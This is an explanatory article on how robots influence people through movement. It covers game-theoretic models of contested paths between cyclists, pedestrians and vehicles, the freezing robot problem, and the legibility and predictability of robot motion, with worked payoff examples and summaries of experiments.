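# How robots influence people through their actions, and how signalling intent can settle conflicts over goals

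## What it means for a robot to influence a person through its actions

Human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies machines working or moving close to people. Much of its difficulty comes from the fact that people, unlike walls, react to what a robot does. A person who sees a robot coming may slow down, step aside or hurry to get past first. A robot that can predict these reactions can also choose its movements to bring about a particular one, which roboticists call influence.

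A cyclist and a pedestrian on a shared path approach a gap between two bollards from opposite sides. Only one fits through at a time, and both want to go first. The pedestrian will probably stop if the cyclist keeps up speed, but walk through if the cyclist coasts and drifts to the side. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a space-sharing conflict, meaning that an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. The paper counts an encounter as an interaction only if both sides adapt. When a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver neither slows nor looks, there is no interaction, because only the pedestrian has adapted.

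A delivery robot in the cyclist's place could treat the pedestrian as a moving obstacle and keep clear. Dragan (2017) argues in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that this approach makes machines far too cautious, and that cars using it may never get to merge on a highway. The alternative is to give the robot a partner model, which predicts how the person will respond to each action the robot might take.

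### The definition of influence

The formal definition uses the terms "reward" and "policy". A reward is a number that scores how well things are going for an agent. For example, the delivery robot might lose one point for each second of delay and a hundred for a collision. A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed so far, such as "keep rolling unless the pedestrian is within three metres".

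Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, start from some initial robot policy and the person's baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the old one, and if the person follows a different policy when facing it. Write r and h for the old policies of robot and human, r′ and h′ for the new ones, R for the robot's total reward and E for its expected value. Then the definition is:

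E[R(r′, h′)] > E[R(r, h)], and h′ ≠ h.

In one example, an autonomous car must keep a human driver to a safe speed. The car first plans to stay in the right lane while the human speeds in the left. If it merges into the left lane instead, the human switches to defensive driving and the car's reward goes up.

Taken literally, the two conditions include a case they should exclude. Suppose a software update gives the delivery robot a quicker route, and the new route happens to pass a bench, where someone gets up and leaves. The robot's reward has risen and a person behaves differently, but the two changes are unrelated. The conditions may also miss a case that should count. If a pedestrian always stops for anything fast, a robot that speeds up changes the pedestrian's action but not their policy. The wording in the same paper's introduction is better, because it requires that the robot's actions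 cause the person's behaviour to shift in a way that improves the robot's performance.

Neither wording requires the person to be better off. In one driving experiment, Sagheb and colleagues gave the car a reward that rose as the human driver slowed down, while the driver earned points for making progress.

Influence is also impossible in many encounters, because it requires what Sagheb and colleagues call interdependence: the robot's actions must affect the person's reward, and the person's actions must affect the robot's. The person must also be willing to change course. These conditions normally hold at the bollards, since a collision or a standoff is bad for both the robot and the pedestrian. They fail if the pedestrian is staring at a phone and never notices the robot, because then the robot's movements can't change what the pedestrian does.

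Why not count every change that a robot produces in a person? Some researchers do. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, measure influence by transfer entropy, which is the drop in uncertainty about one series of events once the history of another is known:

transfer entropy = H(person's next position | person's past) − H(person's next position | person's past and robot's past actions),

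where H stands for uncertainty. They had six people chat with an operator through a remotely driven robot carrying a video screen, and recorded about fifteen minutes of data. Two kinds of movement stood out. People tended to step back just after the robot finished rolling towards them, and to step closer as soon as it began to roll away. On this measure both movements are influential, though the robot had no task that a step in either direction could help or hurt.

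That is a sensible way to discover which movements people respond to. It is less useful for planning, because it gives a robot no basis for preferring one response over another. A robot that accidentally startles a passer-by has changed that person's behaviour but gained nothing, and under Sagheb and colleagues' definition it has not influenced anyone. They call influence "intentional" only in the sense that the robot's planner selects an action for the reaction it predicts. This narrower definition excludes accidental effects, some of which may matter more to the person affected than anything the planner was computing.

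### Signalling and steering

A robot's movement can prompt a useful reaction from a person either by showing what the robot is about to do or by changing which actions are worthwhile for the person.

A robot that signals through its actions influences a person by changing what the person believes. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) consider a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. If the hand takes the direct path, an onlooker is unsure for some time which object it will take. A path that first bends away from the wrong object is longer but makes the goal clear early. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The bent path is more legible and less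 predictable than the straight one.

Steering instead changes the person's options. Dragan describes an autonomous car that merges in front of a human driver because its model predicts that the driver will slow down to make room. The driver doesn't have to work out where the car is going or why, because once the car is there, braking is the better choice.

One test is to imagine a person who already knows the robot's intention. The merging car still makes such a driver brake, but the person watching the bent reach learns nothing new from it. In practice, a single movement often both conveys an intention and directly affects what the other person does. Dragan reports that a simulated car, which planned only by predicting the other driver's reaction, began to back up at an intersection so that the human could go first. The movement served as a signal even though nobody had programmed one. Markkula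 and colleagues distinguish behaviour that gives information about one's own future movement from behaviour that requests movement from others, but they allow one act to do both. A cyclist who accelerates towards the bollards clearly does both.

Signalling counts as influence only if the observer then acts differently and that change benefits the robot. A robot arm that makes its goal clear to someone who only watches has communicated with that person but not influenced them.

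Robots can affect people without moving in any special way. Sagheb and colleagues distinguish influence through action from influence through design, such as a robot's appearance or posture. Robots can also use lights, speech and text, which conveyed a robot's next action better than body movement did in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026). Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were correct, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the six options. Body movements such as leaning and crouching raised the figure to about 44%, lights to 58%, spoken phrases to 82% and written ones to 88%.

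Movement still matters, mainly because a robot has to move, and people will respond to where it goes and how fast, whatever its screen says. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to movement. The researchers had not optimised the body movements for clarity, they kept the robot's path the same within each scenario, and they enlarged the display that carried the text. They also warn that online video may favour explicit signals, which on a real street have to contend with noise, distance and language differences.

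### Shared goals, goal conflict and pure competition

How far a person should trust a robot's signal, and how far the robot should give one, depends on how closely their interests align. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places situations on a range. At one end, any gain for one agent is also a gain for the other, as when a robot and a person cook a meal that both want finished. At the other end are situations like hide-and-seek, where one agent gains only at the other's expense. Between them is a broad range of situations with mixed motives, where the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict.

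The gap between the bollards involves both conflict and common interest. Each party would most like to go first, but only one can. Both would rather go second than collide or stand there waving each other through. This is a goal conflict, in which the preferred outcomes exclude each other, though either agreed outcome may be better than no agreement. Treating such a conflict as a contest would be a mistake. Dafoe and colleagues point out that there are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

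Sharing information about intentions can benefit both sides when their interests overlap even partly, but not when they are wholly opposed. A hider who reveals a hiding place, for example, just loses. Goal conflict is awkward because it gives each side reasons both to reveal its intentions and to hide them. In *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, Bitar and colleagues (2026) simulated lane changes between vehicles that each sought only their own payoff and could signal without reducing it. Vehicles that could choose whether to announce a lane change or attempt it unannounced did better than vehicles that always announced it, and safety improved for everyone involved. So even without a shared goal, it can be worthwhile to signal in some cases and stay silent in others.

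### Tools for analysing an encounter

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. The value an agent places on an outcome is called its payoff; a robot's payoff is its total reward. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose going first is worth 10 to the delivery robot if the pedestrian waits and −20 if the pedestrian goes too, while waiting is worth 2 whatever the pedestrian does. If the pedestrian is equally likely to wait or go, going has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so the robot should wait. Going becomes the better choice once the probability that the pedestrian waits exceeds about 73%.

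A best response is the action that gives an agent the best outcome, given what the other agent does. If the robot is already in the gap, the pedestrian's best response is to wait. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. "Robot goes, pedestrian waits" is one equilibrium and "pedestrian goes, robot waits" is another, so the concept alone can't predict which will happen.

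The order in which agents act can settle a conflict between them. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one agent acts first and the other responds. One solves the game backwards, by working out the follower's best response to each possible first move and then choosing the first move whose response best suits the leader. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes such a game between a cyclist and a driver, in which the cyclist moves first. In the only equilibrium that survives this reasoning, the cyclist rides on and the driver yields. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (2021) applies the same structure to pedestrians and cars, with one leader and one or more followers. The leader's advantage depends on commitment, which means visibly removing or penalising one's own alternatives, so a cyclist who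 can still brake easily is not fully a leader in this sense.

Steering is this calculation carried out by a robot. Let r and h now stand for the robot's and the person's planned movements, R(r, h) for the robot's payoff and U(r, h) for the person's. Dragan writes the planning problem in two steps:

b(r) = the h that maximises U(r, h);

robot's choice = the r that maximises R(r, b(r)).

The robot first predicts the person's best response b(r) to each plan, then selects the plan that does best given that response. Dragan prefers this to assuming that people solve the whole game, which is too hard to compute, tends to have many equilibria when interests differ, and describes everyday human decisions poorly. But this approach assumes that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed, so it leaves out people who try to influence the robot in return, such as a pedestrian who speeds up to make it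 stop.

The remaining tool, Bayes' rule, revises a belief about a hidden fact after an observation. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the pedestrian is equally likely to mean to wait or to go. Pedestrians who mean to wait slow down early 80% of the time, and those who mean to go slow down early 20% of the time. If the pedestrian slows down early, the probability that they mean to wait becomes (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. That is above the 73% threshold, so the robot should now go.

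A person watching a robot revises beliefs about its goal in much the same way as the robot revises its beliefs about the person's, and a legible movement makes this revision quick and correct. An observer learns nothing from an action that is equally likely under every possible goal. For example, someone who mixes batter may be making pancakes or muffins. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) therefore have a robot steer people towards situations in which different goals call for different next actions, so that whatever the person does is informative. In tests of shared cooking and hide-and-seek, the robot inferred the person's goal earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. Unlike signalling, steering can work on an outright opponent.

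### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows if people have certain payoffs and respond in certain ways, but not whether people actually do. Simulations can test far more encounters than any laboratory, but the simulated pedestrian is also a model, and if it resembles the robot's own model of its partner, the results will overstate the robot's performance. Experiments between people show how humans settle goal conflicts through movement, though people may not interpret a robot's movements the same way or treat it as courteously.

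Experiments can show how a robot's movements affect people, because the researcher controls how the robot moves and compares how people respond. But participants in a driving simulator risk losing points, not being injured. Many experiments also last only a few minutes, and studies of repeated encounters are needed to tell whether an effect persists once people have learned the robot's habits. Sagheb and colleagues found that it can fade. Observations on paths and roads capture natural behaviour in situations with real consequences. But as Markkula and colleagues stress, a researcher at the roadside can't know what either party intends. A pedestrian who stops as a cyclist approaches may be yielding or may have stopped for an unrelated reason.

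## A contested path as a game between a cyclist and a pedestrian

The cyclist and the pedestrian at the bollards can each go or yield. Suppose whoever passes first loses nothing, and whoever waits for the other to pass loses 2 points. If both stop, each loses 3, because they have waited and still have to sort out who goes. If both go, they collide and each loses 20. The numbers are made up, but their ranking is plausible for a bump at low speed. In each cell, the cyclist's payoff comes first.

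| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist goes** | −20, −20 | 0, −2 |
| **Cyclist yields** | −2, 0 | −3, −3 |

If the pedestrian goes, the cyclist gets −20 by going and −2 by yielding, so the cyclist should yield. If the pedestrian yields, the cyclist gets 0 by going and −3 by yielding, so the cyclist should go. The pedestrian faces the same payoffs, so the game has the two equilibria described earlier, in which one party goes and the other yields. These are pure equilibria, meaning each party picks one action with certainty.

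There is also an equilibrium that treats them alike. Each party chooses at random, going with some probability p, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Choosing at random only makes sense for someone who is indifferent between the options, so p must make going and yielding equally good for the other party:

payoff from going = −20p + 0 × (1 − p) = −20p

payoff from yielding = −2p − 3(1 − p) = −3 + p

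−20p = −3 + p, so p = 3/21 = 1/7.

Each party's expected payoff is then −20/7, or about −2.86. They collide in 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/49 of encounters, about 2%. In 73.5% they both stop, and in just 24.5% one passes while the other waits.

Now suppose the pedestrian knows that the cyclist will go. The pedestrian yields and gets −2, which is less than the cyclist gets but still better than −2.86. So even the party who gives way gains when the other's intention is clear.

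Making collisions worse prevents most crashes, but it is no substitute for clarity because it replaces them with standoffs. If the payoff for a collision is −200 instead of −20, each party goes with probability 1/67, and they collide about once in 4,500 encounters. But they both stop 97% of the time, and each party's expected payoff is −2.99, slightly lower than before.

The lesson depends on a standoff being worse than an ordinary wait. In the classic game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if both swerve they draw, which is better than losing alone. If the penalty for a standoff at the bollards were only 1 point, the mixed equilibrium would be worth about −1.05, and the pedestrian would rather meet an undecided cyclist than a determined one.

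### Meeting head-on

The game is much easier when the cyclist and pedestrian meet head-on on a wide path and only have to choose a side. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and neither loses points. If they choose differently, they end up face to face and lose 3 points each, which happens half the time if they choose at random. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, mention the familiar result, in which two pedestrians dodge from side to side, and warn that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones.

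Nobody in this situation has a reason to mislead. A pedestrian who leans left wants the cyclist to notice and believe it, and any clear signal works, no matter who gives it first. At the bollards, a clear signal also helps both of them, but each would like to be the one who signals "I am going", so each has a reason to exaggerate.

### Commitment and bluffing

A cyclist who shouts "I can't stop!" will get the gap if the pedestrian believes it, but a cyclist with working brakes can shout it too.

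If shouting carries no penalty, every cyclist who wants the gap will shout. Game theorists call this pooling: honest and dishonest types send the same signal, so the pedestrian learns nothing from hearing it. Whether the pedestrian still yields depends on q, the share of cyclists who really can't stop. A pedestrian who steps out gets −20 if the cyclist has no brakes and 0 if the cyclist is bluffing and brakes. Stepping out averages −20q, while waiting gets −2. So the pedestrian should wait if q is above 1/10, which means bluffing can work even when almost nine in ten cyclists are bluffers. If q is below 1/10, the pedestrian should step out, and a cyclist who really can't stop will occasionally hit someone.

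The signal is believable if only cyclists who can't stop would benefit from sending it. A successful bluff gains 2 points, since the cyclist passes at 0 instead of waiting at −2, while a cyclist with no brakes avoids a loss of 20. This is the case when sending the signal loses the cyclist between 2 and 20 points.

Physics can also vouch for the claim. Camara and Fox, in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, work out the distance a vehicle needs in order to stop:

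stopping distance = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and ground, and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a cyclist doing 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.5, this comes to about 7.5 metres. Twenty metres away, "I can't stop" is false. Five metres away it is true, whatever the cyclist would prefer, and an attentive pedestrian can judge as much from the speed and the distance. (How people read intentions from subtler features of a movement is a matter for the next section.)

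But by then the pedestrian may have no time left to react either. Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken* summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a player wins by committing while the other side still has the last clear chance to swerve, which turns a simultaneous game into a sequential one. If both parties commit at the same moment, they each get −20.

A penalty for backing down can also commit the cyclist to going. If the pedestrian goes, the cyclist normally loses 2 by yielding and 20 by going, so the penalty must exceed 18 for the cyclist to prefer going. Feeling silly about braking is too small a penalty to do this.

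Robots cannot easily bluff. According to Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a good way to win at Chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose, and autonomous vehicles cannot do this. Pedestrians know that such a car has no drunk or distracted driver and will obey the law, so they can step out in front of it as long as it has room to brake.

### What moving first is worth

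Suppose the cyclist can act first and irrevocably. If the cyclist goes, the pedestrian's best response is to yield, and the cyclist gets 0. If the cyclist yields, the pedestrian goes and the cyclist gets −2. So the cyclist goes. Moving first earns the cyclist 2 points more than moving second, and 2.86 more than the mixed equilibrium. The pedestrian also gets 0.86 more than in the mixed equilibrium, because they know what the cyclist has done when they choose.

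This advantage can be strong enough to override a traffic rule. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* includes a leader-follower game between a cyclist and a driver, drawn from Bjørnskau's work on zebra crossings in Norway. The cyclist can yield, dismount and walk across, or ride across. The usual regulations give cyclists priority only if they dismount. But a driver facing a cyclist who is already riding across still does better to yield, and a cyclist who knows this has no reason to dismount.

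In the same paper's second model, a pedestrian moves first and a car responds, but physical limits restrict the pedestrian's advantage. The pedestrian needs about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane. Under the paper's braking assumptions, the pedestrian can cross without affecting an automated car travelling at 30 km/h if the car is more than about 22 metres away. Between about 13 and 22 metres, the pedestrian can still cross, but the car has to brake. If the car is any closer, the pedestrian should stay on the pavement. With a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the 13-metre boundary moves out to about 21 metres, so pedestrians have far fewer chances to make the car brake than they do with a quick-reacting automated car.

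### Two ways a robot gets stuck

A cautious delivery robot in the cyclist's place may never get through the gap. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, but they use the name for two different failures.

One is a fault in the robot's planner. Suppose the robot predicts that every pedestrian will carry on as before, whatever the robot does. On a quiet path it will find a way through, but in a dense crowd the predicted paths cover every route ahead, so the planner finds nothing safe and the robot stops. A person in the same spot would get through, because people make room for one another. Trautman and Krause described this problem in 2010. More accurate forecasts of each pedestrian's walk won't solve it if they leave out how the pedestrian reacts to the robot.

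The assumption about reactions is a modelling choice. In *Game theoretical framework for bicycle operations*, Hoogendoorn, Gavriilidou and colleagues (2021) modelled cycle traffic in which a rider can assume that other riders will cooperate, hold their speed and course, or act as a "demon opponent". They simulated the effects of each assumption but did not try to show that real cyclists reason this way. A robot that always expected demon opponents would be too cautious to make much progress.

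The other failure occurs when pedestrians exploit a robot that always yields. The pedestrian's best response is to go, and once pedestrians learn this they can push in every time. The robot loses 2 points per pedestrian, so it loses as many points by yielding to ten in a row as it would in a collision. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, use the name mainly in this sense, and argue that such a vehicle would make no progress in busy areas if every pedestrian behaved optimally.

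These two failures need different solutions. If a robot is stuck because it plans as if nobody will make room, a partner model that includes people's reactions will get it moving. Such a model won't help a robot that people have learned to exploit, because it will correctly predict that they are about to step in front of the robot, so that robot needs to make stepping out less worthwhile for them.

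The best-known evidence of how often people exploit a vehicle in this way comes from trials of autonomous minibuses in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. The buses stopped for anyone in front of them. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) reports that some pedestrians appeared to learn this within days and began stepping out on purpose. According to an earlier paper by Camara, Romano and colleagues, some did it just for fun. Pedestrians stepped out on purpose about once every three hours, which was a nuisance but far from enough to bring the buses to a standstill. Most people evidently had some reason not to exploit the buses, whether manners, caution or lack of interest, that the payoff table leaves out.

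### The sequential chicken model

The table also treats the encounter as a single decision, whereas a real cyclist and pedestrian have several seconds to slow down or keep going. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) proposes a model that allows for this, called sequential chicken.

Two agents approach a crossing point at right angles, each along a row of squares. On every turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They see each other's positions but exchange no other signals, and they cannot swerve or stop completely. They lose time with each turn of travel, and both lose much more if they collide. Both know that they have the same preferences.

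Each turn is then a small game like the one in the table, except that its payoffs are the values of the positions that the moves lead to. If the agents are y and x squares from the crossing, the value of their position is the equilibrium value of this game:

| | Other agent slow | Other agent fast |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent slow** | value of (y − 1, x − 1) | value of (y − 1, x − 2) |
| **One agent fast** | value of (y − 2, x − 1) | value of (y − 2, x − 2) |

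A computer solves the game from the positions nearest the crossing outwards. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) defines a collision as both agents being within the last two squares, numbered 1 and 0. Suppose both are three squares away. If both go fast, they land on square 1 together and collide. If both go slow, they land on square 2, from which every move ends in a collision. They are safe only if one goes fast and the other goes slow. Suppose a collision is a loss of 100, and slowing down while the other goes ahead is a loss of 1. Each agent then goes fast with probability 100/199, just over one half, and expects to lose about 50. The computer uses this expected loss to solve the positions further back, where it gives both agents a strong reason to settle who yields before they get this close.

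Some games have several equilibria, and a vehicle must act on one without consulting anyone. Fox and colleagues propose a method they call meta-strategy convergence, which starts from an equal mixture of the reasonable equilibria. Each simulated player then repeatedly adjusts to the other's past play until both settle on a single equilibrium. The researchers argue that two rational strangers should arrive at the same one.

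In the solution, agents rarely yield when they are far from the crossing, but the probability of yielding rises towards one half as they get closer. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, this breaks the tie, and the one who is ahead passes at full speed. The chance that somebody has yielded approaches certainty, but a small probability of collision always remains.

It is less clear how the result changes when one side is more vulnerable. Camara and Fox report in their review that the weaker agent then yields more often. According to Soni and Fox, the stronger agent yields less often and the pedestrian's probabilities stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium of the payoff table, the more vulnerable side instead yields less often than the other. If a collision has a payoff of −200 for the pedestrian and −20 for the cyclist, the pedestrian goes with probability 1/7 and the cyclist with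 probability 1/67, because each side's probability of going must leave the other indifferent between going and yielding. A designer deciding how assertive to make a robot therefore gets a different answer depending on which equilibrium the method selects.

### Fitting the model to people

The model doesn't specify how much people mind a collision compared with a delay. Researchers have estimated this by finding the values that make people's actual moves most probable, allowing for some random moves.

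Camara, Romano and colleagues began with a board game. Sixteen people played in pairs, each secretly choosing a card marked 1 or 2 on every turn. A collision penalty close to zero best fit their choices. In another round, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, while a collision left both with nothing. Collisions became more frequent. The researchers suspected that the game made people think about winning rather than safety. A simpler explanation is that a player who crashed instead of coming second gave up only one chocolate.

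In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had nine pairs of volunteers play the game by walking on a floor grid while a laser scanner tracked them. The model fitted well, with only 11% of actions counted as departures from optimal play. But the fitted penalty for a collision was equal to a delay of two thirds of a turn, a little over a second. The researchers attributed this to the safety of the laboratory, the temptation to treat the task as a race, and bumping into a fellow participant not being so bad.

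The finding reversed in virtual reality. Camara, Dickinson and Fox had people cross a virtual road in front of a car that played sequential chicken. The car approached at 30 km/h and could slow to 15 km/h, but it never stopped. In the first experiment, with 11 participants, people crossed ahead of it in only 6 of 55 encounters. In a park setting with a smaller vehicle that slowed to 4 km/h, they did so in 30 of 88. In the fitted model, the penalty for a collision was 330 and the value of time was zero, but a far larger penalty would have fit the data about equally well.

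People minded virtual cars more than cardboard ones, which is encouraging, but it is less clear that this supports the model. A person who places no value on time has nothing to bargain over and should wait. The share of actions treated as mistakes also rose, to 32% in a second road experiment and 21% in the park, so the model fitted best where the stakes were least realistic.

Soni and Fox carried out the first test with a real vehicle, a small self-driving pod with a person on board holding a cut-off switch. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. For safety, the pod moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so participants had to take tiny steps to match it. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments. The probability that they had yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres to nearly one close to the crossing, much as the model predicts. In the last metre, however, almost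 everyone yielded, whereas the model predicts a 50% chance of yielding.

The fitted penalty for a collision was 3 seconds, although the pod's controller used 100. Participants knew that someone would stop the pod if necessary, and three times they deliberately walked in front of it to test this. The experiment also didn't include a pod that always yielded for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the participants' yielding was due to the pod's assertiveness.

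Other data suggest that people do not play the equilibrium. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and studied 32 pairs. Behaviour varied widely between pairs and did not follow the Nash equilibrium. A behavioural game-theoretic model, which does not assume perfectly rational players, reduced prediction error by about two thirds or more compared with the baseline. Mohammadi, Kalantari and colleagues likewise found in *Cyclists' interactions with professional and non-professional drivers* that behavioural game models predicted cyclists' crossing decisions better than standard statistical models. Game theory seems suited to modelling these interactions, provided the model does not assume perfect rationality.

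### Does a vehicle need a threat?

Camara and Fox conclude from sequential chicken that a vehicle that can only yield or drive on must have a small probability of deliberately hitting a pedestrian, or it will make no progress. The credible threat of a collision makes enough people yield.

The model doesn't quite support this. In the payoff table, a pedestrian should yield to any robot that goes with probability above 1/7. If the robot is certain to go, the pedestrian always yields and nobody gets hurt. Collisions occur in the mixed equilibrium because both parties randomise, which they do because nothing distinguishes them. Fox and colleagues limit their result to cases where position is the only signal of intent.

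A better signal can settle whose turn it is, but it can't replace the threat by itself, because something still has to make pushing in worse than waiting. A light at the bollards, for example, could give each side priority half the time. If both obeyed it, each would average −1, far better than −2.86. But people obey such a light partly because crossing against it is dangerous. If the robot brakes for everyone regardless of the light, a pedestrian who ignores it gets 0 instead of −2.

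Traffic rules, and not only the vehicle, can determine who yields. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* first models automated cars that always stop, and finds that cyclists always ride out in front of them. With human drivers, cyclists in the mixed equilibrium ride out only about 6% of the time. When the paper removes the cyclists' priority and adds a fine for crossing in front of a car, the only equilibrium is for cyclists to yield and automated cars to go. This result depends on enforcement, and few cities will want to fine people for crossing a path.

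The safety objection to a threat of collision is hard to answer, because a threat only deters people who notice it. The pedestrian most likely to be hit is a child or someone looking at a phone, not the prankster the threat was meant for. Camara and Fox's review itself calls deliberate collisions unethical, and says a court might regard a death caused by such programming as premeditated. It also describes an arms race. If people yield to whatever could hurt them most, road users who value their time have a reason to buy heavier vehicles.

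The review proposes replacing the collision with a milder penalty that happens more often. Suppose the robot always stops before hitting the pedestrian, but with probability q it stops late and uncomfortably close, and the pedestrian loses d points. A pedestrian who steps out then loses qd points on average, while one who waits loses 2, so the pedestrian should wait whenever qd is greater than 2. A penalty of 20 points would have to occur more than one time in ten, and a penalty of 3 more than two times in three. Horns and jets of water are also being discussed, but Camara and Fox prefer to have the vehicle enter the pedestrian's personal space, which the anthropologist Edward Hall placed between 0.45 and 1.2 metres from the body.

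Soni and Fox suggest that their fitted penalty of 3 seconds may partly reflect this kind of discomfort, since their model counts a near miss as a collision. If so, the penalty is small, and might deter someone from pushing in to save two seconds, but not ten.

Camara, Dickinson and Fox expected milder penalties to let vehicles make progress within existing regulations, but a year later the review described the legal status of inflicting even small harms on the public as unclear. The closest precedent it cited was Facebook's experiment of showing some users sad news without their consent, which was not well received.

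Crowding people is also safe only at low speed. By the stopping-distance formula, with the same friction as before, a robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop within a metre only if its speed is at most about 2.3 metres per second, or 8 km/h. A delivery robot on a footpath could stay below that speed, but a car at ordinary road speed could not enter someone's personal space and still be sure of stopping.

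## How a movement can signal an intention

When a cyclist and a pedestrian approach each other on a wide path, both benefit if the pedestrian can tell early which side the cyclist will take. The cyclist can show this by steering to that side sooner and further than necessary. How much further depends on how the pedestrian interprets the movement, so a robot in the cyclist's place needs to model that interpretation.

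*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) proposed a model that much later work builds on. In this model, a movement is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

### From a path to a goal

The model assumes that people expect others to move efficiently towards their goals. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and even infants show surprise when an action makes no sense for its goal. Efficiency needs a measure, so the model gives every path a cost, such as its length. The most predictable path to a goal is then the cheapest one. An observer who ruled out all other paths would be baffled by the slightest wobble, so the model lets other paths happen too, but makes them exponentially less likely as their cost rises:

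probability of a path ∝ exp(−cost),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule turns this around to give the observer's belief about the goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

To find P(path so far | goal), one would have to add up the probabilities of all the complete paths to that goal that begin with the piece already seen, and divide by the total for all paths to that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa avoid this by letting the cheapest path stand in for all the others, which gives

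P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal),

detour = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal.

Suppose a delivery robot is heading for one of two doors 4 metres ahead, one a metre to its left and the other a metre to its right. An onlooker starts out thinking both doors equally likely and expects the robot to favour short paths, with length measured in metres. If the robot drives straight at the right-hand door, then halfway there it has made no detour for that door and a detour of 0.44 metres for the other. The onlooker's belief in the right-hand door is 1/(1 + exp(−0.44)), or 61%. Suppose instead that the robot drives diagonally to a point 2 metres directly in front of the right-hand door, then turns and drives straight ahead. At the turning point, the detours are 0.11 metres for the right-hand door and 0.94 metres for the left, and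 the belief is 70%, which is 9 percentage points higher for a path 11 centimetres longer.

The legibility score of a whole path averages this belief over time, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt,

where T is the duration of the movement. The predictability score is simply exp(−cost of the whole path). To generate legible motion, a planner starts with the most predictable path and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction raises the legibility score. The path then bends away from the wrong goal. Animators have long exaggerated movements in this way, but Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program any exaggeration into the planner.

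Researchers still use these formulas. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) measures legibility with the same score, with path length as the cost. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) applies the same observer model to several onlookers at once and to motion that is deliberately hard to read.

### When clear motion is also expected motion

A predictable path maximises P(path | goal), and a legible path maximises P(goal | path). By Bayes' rule, P(goal | path) also depends on how well the same path would suit the other goals. The two paths coincide when the efficient path to the true goal would be a very poor way to reach any other. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor. A robot driving towards one end is obviously not going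 to the other, so exaggerating its motion would not make its goal any clearer.

But someone walking towards that robot already knows where it is going and wants to know which side it will pass on. Driving straight down the middle makes the robot's destination clear but doesn't show which side it will take. One therefore has to specify which intentions the observer is choosing between before judging whether a movement is legible.

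The direct path is also the clearest one when the goal is the middle of three objects in a row, because any bend would suggest one of the neighbours. It still may not be very clear.

Legible and efficient movements differ when goals are close together, because an efficient path to one is then nearly efficient for the other. Short distances have a similar effect, since switching to the other goal would take so little extra movement that an onlooker can't rule it out. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. That system learns to generate legible movements from examples, but someone has to set by hand how much it exaggerates them. A setting that suits an ambiguous scene would waste effort at an unambiguous crossing.

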